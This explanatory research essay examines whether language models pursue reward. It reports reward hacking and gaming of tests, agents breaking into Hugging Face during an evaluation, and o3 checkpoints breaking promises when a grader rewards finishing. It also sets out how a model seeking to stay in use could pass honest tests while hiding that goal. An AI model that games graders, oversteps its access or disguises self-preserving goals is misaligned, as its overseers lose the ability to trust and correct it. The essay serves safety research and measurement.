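A learner that always tries to move on needs about 102 steps for each round and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the people who set the reward mistakenly give the stepping stone a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Under this faulty reward, moving on earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying earns 5 per step. The learner that does best by the faulty reward therefore stays on the stepping stone forever. Under the true reward, it loses 1 on every step, the worst possible result.

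A program that learns the reward from people's choices can easily mistake a means for an end. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for her health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose with the future in mind, a common method of learning from choices between single steps recovers the long-term value of each state instead of its reward. They haven't proved that complex environments are equally sensitive to such mistakes, though they expect many to be.

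In this example, a network that pursued its reward would do what its makers did not want. So whether a network pursues its reward is a separate question from whether it does what people intended.

### What reward hacking shows

Language models often earn reward in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model may write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Many people take this as proof that models want reward.

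Turner replies that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended solution that the scorer accepts, as with the test cases. In *reward optimisation*, it acts to raise the number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes it. He argues that nearly everything researchers have seen is specification gaming, which his argument never ruled out. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of trials.

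A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether the model wants reward either. A model that writes "To get a higher reward, I should do this" might have reward as its goal, but it might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating stories about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, likewise point out that a model can hack from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped. Other cases look less like habit. In one they cite, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported that August that the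 agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 research in which training on obvious reward hacks made models misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, partly prevented this. The same rewarded act can therefore affect later behaviour differently depending on the instructions given with it, which is hard to explain if reward strengthens only the act.

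### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model aims at reward by changing its beliefs about what earned reward. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the process that scores its output. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval as a means to something else.

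Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest test, but capable models may recognise this as a test. One model appeared loyal to the users because it followed their preference over the grader's, but it had reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore used a less direct method.

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a fictional world. In one version, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the Python language), while users prefer ordinary loops.
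2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that exchanged the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The result is a single number:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the users has a negative gap. The documents had to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences because, in early trials with only one preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A change in style then didn't show whether the model was following the grader or the users.

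Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time, and the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users scored as leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, but the result leaves some doubt about the measure.

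They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew as training went on, though the increase was uncertain on some sets. Its preferences changed much less when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities.

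Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a task it could complete only by using that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version reverses these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
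|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it trained on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promises at a rate close to this 87 per cent, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make an honest model dishonest. The model became honest when it learned that honesty was rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

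The gap also grew in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. For comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points to 86 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues note that this matches Redwood's impression that Kimi had taken up hacking less thoroughly.

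Other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how tasks were graded or overseen as capabilities training continued. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that during such training a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a late o3 checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

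According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal activity representing the grader in its model Claude Fable 5 during training. Suppressing this activity reportedly changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using this representation.

These findings count against Ringer's claim that a model can't aim at reward because it never sees it. A model can infer what the grader will score highly and act on that inference. The findings don't refute Turner's narrower claim about the reward number itself, since a model that writes promises or loops to suit a grader is still producing answers for the grader to judge. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how strong the tendency is in the model OpenAI released.

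### Tests that would separate the possible goals

A model that pursues its reward and one that pursues the outcome that accompanied reward in training will behave alike as long as reward and outcome coincide. The table shows how each of these models, and a third that pursues the grader's approval, should behave when reward and outcome diverge, assuming that each model believes what it learns about its situation.

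| Situation | Pursues the number | Pursues the grader's approval | Pursues the rewarded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader now rewards something else | Switches | Switches | Carries on as before |
| The model can set its own reward to the maximum without doing the task | Sets it | Sets it only if the grader would approve | Does the task |
| Nobody will grade the task | Has no reason to do it | Has no reason to do it | Does the task |

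Højmark and colleagues tested the first situation. The second is closest to what Turner denied would happen. He has said he would be proved wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that chose more reward over a completed task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings, and that also tried to influence the reward signal itself. A model trained on instructions or examples of reward-maximising would not count.

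Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes a version of the second situation called an *honest test*. Developers would give a model real control over its weights and training in an isolated container, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. However, the model may suspect a trick, and training it to behave well in such tests may only teach it to disbelieve the offer.

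A model could also decline the reward because its goal is to stay in use, so that it keeps influencing what happens after training. Redwood Research predicts which goals training will favour by estimating how much the actions each goal leads to would increase this influence, and the goal of staying in use does well by that measure. Such a model would turn down the maximum reward if it expected developers to discard a model that took it. In an honest test it would look just like a model that cared about the task. To tell the two apart, developers would need a situation in which doing the task well made them less likely to keep the model, and the model would have to believe this.
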